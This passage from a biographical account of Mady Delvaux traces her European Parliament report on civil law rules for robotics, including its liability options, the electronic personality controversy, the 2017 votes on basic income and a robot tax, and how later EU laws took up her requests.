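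However, Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal through a legislative initiative report. The rapporteur's draft includes an annex describing what the law should contain. The other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate the text, and other interested committees give opinions. Parltrack, a database of Parliament's work, lists shadows from five groups and opinions from six committees for the robotics report.

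After the lead committee has voted, the full Parliament must approve the request by an absolute majority of its members. With 751 seats, that was 376 votes, so staying away had the same effect as voting against. The European Parliament's *Robots* explains that the Commission can still refuse but must give its reasons. An ordinary resolution would not have created that treaty duty.

Delvaux sometimes overstated this power. In April 2015 she said that Parliament would be the first in the world to discuss and create a legal framework for robotics, but Parliament could create one only if the Commission proposed it and the governments agreed.

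The draft is dated 31 May 2016, sixteen months after the committee decided to form the group. Its explanatory statement argues that the EU should act because member states were already developing different rules for a technology that crosses borders. The draft follows RoboLaw in treating cars, drones, care robots and medical robots separately. It also asks for a common European definition of "smart autonomous robots", based on their ability to act autonomously and adapt their behaviour, although the researchers who had inspired Delvaux had advised against making such abilities the main test. The other committees had until October to respond.

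## The robotics report and her defence of it, 2016 to the present

Delvaux's draft drew 926 amendments across all the committees involved, by Parltrack's count, and 19 of them were her own. The final text kept most of her plan but softened its boldest parts, and she made some of those changes herself.

### What Parliament asked for

Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on who pays when a robot causes damage, covering developments foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years. Producers or owners would have to insure some kinds of robot, as car owners insure their cars, and a fund would compensate victims where no insurance applied. Parliament also wanted to ensure that injured people never received less compensation just because a robot had caused the harm.

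Parliament also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence, which would advise public authorities and monitor new uses. Delvaux told Weng that she wanted lawyers and philosophers on its staff as well as engineers. Parliament also proposed an EU register of advanced robots and common criteria for choosing where countries allow tests in real streets. It said advanced robots should carry a black box that records what they do and the logic behind their decisions.

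A voluntary ethics charter came with the resolution. It contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for the committees that review research, and model "licences" for designers and users. The licences are lists of principles, since nobody issues or revokes them. Under these principles, designers should build in a kill switch and make sure people can tell that a robot is a robot, and users may not convert one into a weapon.

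Under one of the more practical requests, manufacturers of robotic prostheses and implants would have to give the design and source code to an independent body, so that people who depend on these devices could still get them repaired if the maker stopped doing so.

### Electronic persons, before and after

Delvaux's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a draft of May 2016, listed options for the Commission to study. One was electronic personality, under which the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage. Another item described a fund that could receive investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services, so a robot could have had something like an income. The draft also called it increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal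 status.

The item in Delvaux's adopted resolution is much narrower. It places the new status "in the long run", omits the payments to robots, and drops the phrase about rights, leaving only responsibility for damage. Under a separate paragraph, responsibility must lie with a human, at least for now.

Delvaux had a hand in this retreat. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that she proposed an amendment linking the item to a time when technology allowed far more autonomous robots. She also withdrew her own preference for strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was at fault. Other requests changed too, as a comparison with the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the committee's version, makes clear:

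| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee, January 2017 | Adopted, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strict liability as the rule | Commission to choose between strict liability and risk management after a study | Same |
| EU agency | Create one | Consider creating one | Same |
| Company reports on robots and the social contributions they save | Compulsory | Dropped | Dropped |
| Tax on robots' work | Not mentioned | To be examined | Removed |
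| Basic income | Countries should seriously consider it | To be part of a wider debate | Removed |
| Collective claims by consumers | Not mentioned | To be studied | Removed |

### One accident, three rules

Suppose a robot that delivers meals in a hospital learns over several months that a certain corridor is the quickest route. One evening it comes round the corner too fast and knocks down an amateur cellist who has come to play for the patients. Her broken hip costs €40,000, and her ruined cello was worth €30,000. The robot left the factory in good order, and nobody at the hospital told it to use that corridor.

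Under ordinary negligence rules, a victim would have to find someone who could have foreseen and prevented the accident. Under the 1985 product directive, the victim would have to prove a defect. Parliament feared that a victim might be unable to do either.

Strict liability would require the cellist to prove only her losses and that the robot caused them. The resolution does not specify who pays. In a European Parliament interview, *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), Delvaux said the manufacturer would, and that it could then turn to its suppliers. The manufacturer would owe the cellist €70,000 however careful it had been.

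Under the risk-management approach, liability depends on who could have reduced the danger. The manufacturer pays if it could have limited the robot's speed near people and did not, but if it supplied a speed limiter and the hospital switched it off, the hospital pays. This puts the cost on whoever can prevent the next accident, but the cellist may wait a long time while the two argue. Compulsory insurance would matter most here, because an insurer could pay her first and settle the dispute later.

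If the robot had electronic personality, it would owe the money itself and pay from a fund linked to its registration number. The manufacturer, the programmer and the hospital could all contribute to the fund in return for limits on their own liability. If the fund held €20,000, the cellist might recover no more than that for the cello. But Parliament did not want the law to limit compensation for injuries just because a robot caused them. It did not say who would pay the €40,000 for her hip if paying for the cello had already used up the fund.

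People and companies would provide all the money for compensation whether or not the robot was a legal person. A fund with limited contributions does not require the robot to have legal personality, and the resolution lists such funds as separate options. Electronic personality would be most useful if nobody else could be held responsible, and Delvaux and her critics disagreed about whether that could happen.

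For many robots, the other two rules, strict liability and risk management, would both make the manufacturer liable. In January 2017 Delvaux explained that strict liability would fall on the manufacturer because it was best placed to limit the damage. In 2018 she described risk management as holding liable the person best placed to prevent the risk.

### The votes

The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) correctly described electronic persons as a long-term possibility that the Commission should consider. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* reported that members had voted to propose granting legal status to robots. It quoted a passage on machines' responsibility for their "acts or omissions"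 from the original draft, but the committee had already rewritten that passage as an open question.

The full Parliament debated the report on 15 February. According to the European Parliament's multilingual verbatim record, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), Delvaux opened by assuring members that robots are not human beings and that she wanted to support the European robotics industry. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, compared her report to a cheap novel and called legal personality for robots a bioethical "no-go". The Austrian socialist Evelyn Regner pointed out that many kinds of company have legal personality and asked Gericke whether he had read the report.

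Others had more substantial objections. Gilles Lebreton of the French far right and Marijana Petir, a Croatian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), argued that the new status would free manufacturers of responsibility. José Bové, a French Green, thought the word "person" was dangerous in a legal text because it had always referred to humans or groups of humans.

An attempt to delete the item on electronic personality failed the next day. Parltrack's record of what appears to be that roll call shows that the vote did not split neatly between left and right. The German Greens voted for deletion alongside Polish conservatives, most socialists voted against, and the German EPP members split 16 to 12.

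Parliament then adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to its press release, carried by EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017). The official summary of Delvaux's report gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, perhaps by confusion with another vote. The press release is more likely to be right, since several news reports from that week match it. Both totals exceed the 376 votes needed to request legislation. But on the lower figure, Delvaux would have lost if 21 supporters had abstained, so she needed votes from the centre and right.

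### Universal income and the robot tax

Those groups disliked the social part of the report most. Delvaux told the plenary that studies had reached different conclusions about robots' effect on jobs and that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created. Many citizens were worried, and she thought politicians should prepare for several outcomes. If work did become scarce, everyone would still need enough income for a decent life. She therefore wanted a rational debate, supported by research, on a universal income and new sources of money to fund it, and she did not want that debate "killed before it has begun".

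Basic Income News (2017) reports that she personally supported a universal income. As a former minister of social security, she also had good reason to worry about finance. Countries collect social contributions on workers' pay but not on robots' work, so a country where robots replace many workers could lose revenue just as more people need help.

Three members who had written opinions for other committees argued against her. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, said that a robot tax would kill innovation and drive engineers elsewhere, leaving Europeans to use robots made by others. She also opposed strict liability and electronic personality, arguing that people could not be active and responsible users if the law shifted all responsibility to manufacturers or robots.

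Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, said the belief that robots would take everyone's job was "simply not true". She expected robotics to add more than €1 trillion to the European economy by 2025, and wanted legislators to deal with machines that existed. She thought electronic persons were science fiction and that Europe did not need a new agency.

Michał Boni, a Polish member of the EPP, thought it was the wrong time for new taxes or strong regulation. He preferred voluntary codes and programmes to help workers adapt to new jobs, which he considered better than a basic income.

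Boni had the best answer to Delvaux, because he at least offered displaced workers retraining. But retraining only works if there are jobs to retrain for, and Delvaux had asked what to do if there were none. Charanzová was surer about jobs than the evidence allowed. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, said in the same debate that studies predicted anything from catastrophe to job growth. Kallas had a fair point about a tax, but the committee had only asked for someone to examine one.

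Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech EPP member, objected more simply that basic income had nothing to do with civil law on robots. Delvaux had attached a large social question to a report about liability, which gave members who supported the liability rules a reason to vote against part of her text.

Parliament rejected the passage on basic income by 328 votes to 286, with 8 abstentions, and the one on a robot tax by 302 to 288, with 22 abstentions. The committee had already weakened the first passage to a debate on employment, tax and social systems that might include a basic income. Basic Income News described the vote as being on whether to "seriously consider" a basic income, which was the wording of the 2016 draft.

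The defeat did not surprise her. Basic Income News had reported in January that she doubted the idea would survive the plenary. But Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* described her as "much embittered" by the changes to her text. In her statement, she said she was pleased that the report had passed, but accused a right-wing coalition of liberals, the EPP and conservatives of refusing to consider possible harm to the job market.

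That was partly unfair, because the adopted text still asks the Commission to track which jobs robots create and destroy, and to study the possible effects on social security systems. Parliament was willing to look at the problem but refused to discuss her two remedies. Industry doubted that there was a problem. According to Insurance Journal (2017), the International Federation of Robotics argued that robots create jobs by raising productivity, and pointed to the German car industry, which has many robots and many workers. That correlation is weak evidence, since a growing company may buy robots and hire people at the same time.

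### The open letter of 2018

Delvaux was never enthusiastic about electronic personality, and she became less so over time. In July 2016 she told Weng that it could be "a possible way forward" for highly autonomous robots. She said that self-driving cars and drones came first, and that the new status might follow later. In January 2017 she compared a limited form of it to the legal personality of companies. She said it would be useful at least where someone needed compensation, and that it would take time. A month later, in her closing speech to the plenary, she insisted that the report only asked the Commission to explore the idea.

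In April 2018, 162 experts sent the Commission an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. They argued that the idea rested on the mistaken belief that nobody could prove who was liable for a robot's actions. They also said it overestimated what robots could do and reflected a superficial understanding of them, distorted by science fiction. They rejected the comparison with companies because human beings represent and direct a company.

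Delvaux replied on 13 April. According to Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked for a study. She accused the experts of reading only part of her report, which surprised her because some had contributed to the preparatory work. She said she preferred the risk-management approach and referred the experts to paragraph 53.

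The text supports her main point. It lists electronic personality among the possible solutions to "explore, analyse and consider". The annex, which sets out what the directive should contain, requires insurance and a fund but does not mention electronic persons. This was already true of the 2016 draft.

Her other points are weaker. Paragraph 53 states no preference between strict liability and risk management, and leaves the Commission to decide. If anything, her first draft favoured strict liability. The experts' position should not have surprised her either, because *European civil law rules in robotics*, a 2016 study for her own committee, had already warned against legal personality for robots. Its author, Nathalie Nevejans, signed the open letter.

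Asking only for a study does not answer the charge that the study starts from a false premise. The resolution states that when a robot takes autonomous decisions, traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible". The experts denied this. The hospital accident suggests that they were largely right, because even if it is hard to show who was at fault, a law can specify in advance that the manufacturer or the owner is liable regardless of fault.

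A few days later Delvaux gave a fuller answer in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018). She said the idea of electronic personality came from experts, including Bertolini and the Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan, who wanted a way to compensate victims when nobody else was liable. She also reported consumer associations' objection that companies might take bigger risks if they no longer had to answer for their products. Her favourite option "so far" was risk management, together with compulsory insurance. This was a better defence than her press release, which covered only what the report had asked for, because it also addressed what electronic personality would do.

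### What became of her requests

The Commission did not propose the directive while Delvaux was in Parliament. Moedas had said in the plenary debate that the Commission needed to consult more widely before deciding whether new laws were necessary. In 2018 Delvaux told Leaders League that Europe was already behind and that she had hoped for a proposal before the term ended. That year she also wrote an article for the Green European Journal on making technology serve workers and reduce inequality, and a committee opinion on industrial policy for AI and robotics. Parliament adopted a resolution on that subject in February 2019, and she left Parliament that July.

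Parliament soon abandoned electronic personality, the part of Delvaux's plan that had caused her the most trouble, but kept much of her plan for compensation. In October 2020 it adopted a new request for liability rules, drafted by the German EPP member Axel Voss, who had spoken in the 2017 debate. The request stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. People or companies operating high-risk systems would be strictly liable and have to carry insurance, while other operators would be liable only for fault.

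The AI Act of 2024 covers several of her other requests. Companies must design high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and must register many of these systems in an EU database. They must also tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Member states must provide supervised environments for testing. The Commission set up an AI Office within its own departments instead of a separate agency. The Act does not provide for accident compensation, a robot tax or a basic income.

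In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

That leaves the product liability directive of 2024, which replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI. As under the 1985 law, the cellist would not have to prove fault, but she would have to show that the hospital's robot was defective. The court would take into account the robot's ability to go on learning after the sale. It could also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the technology made one excessively difficult to prove. EU law still does not require anyone to insure the robot.
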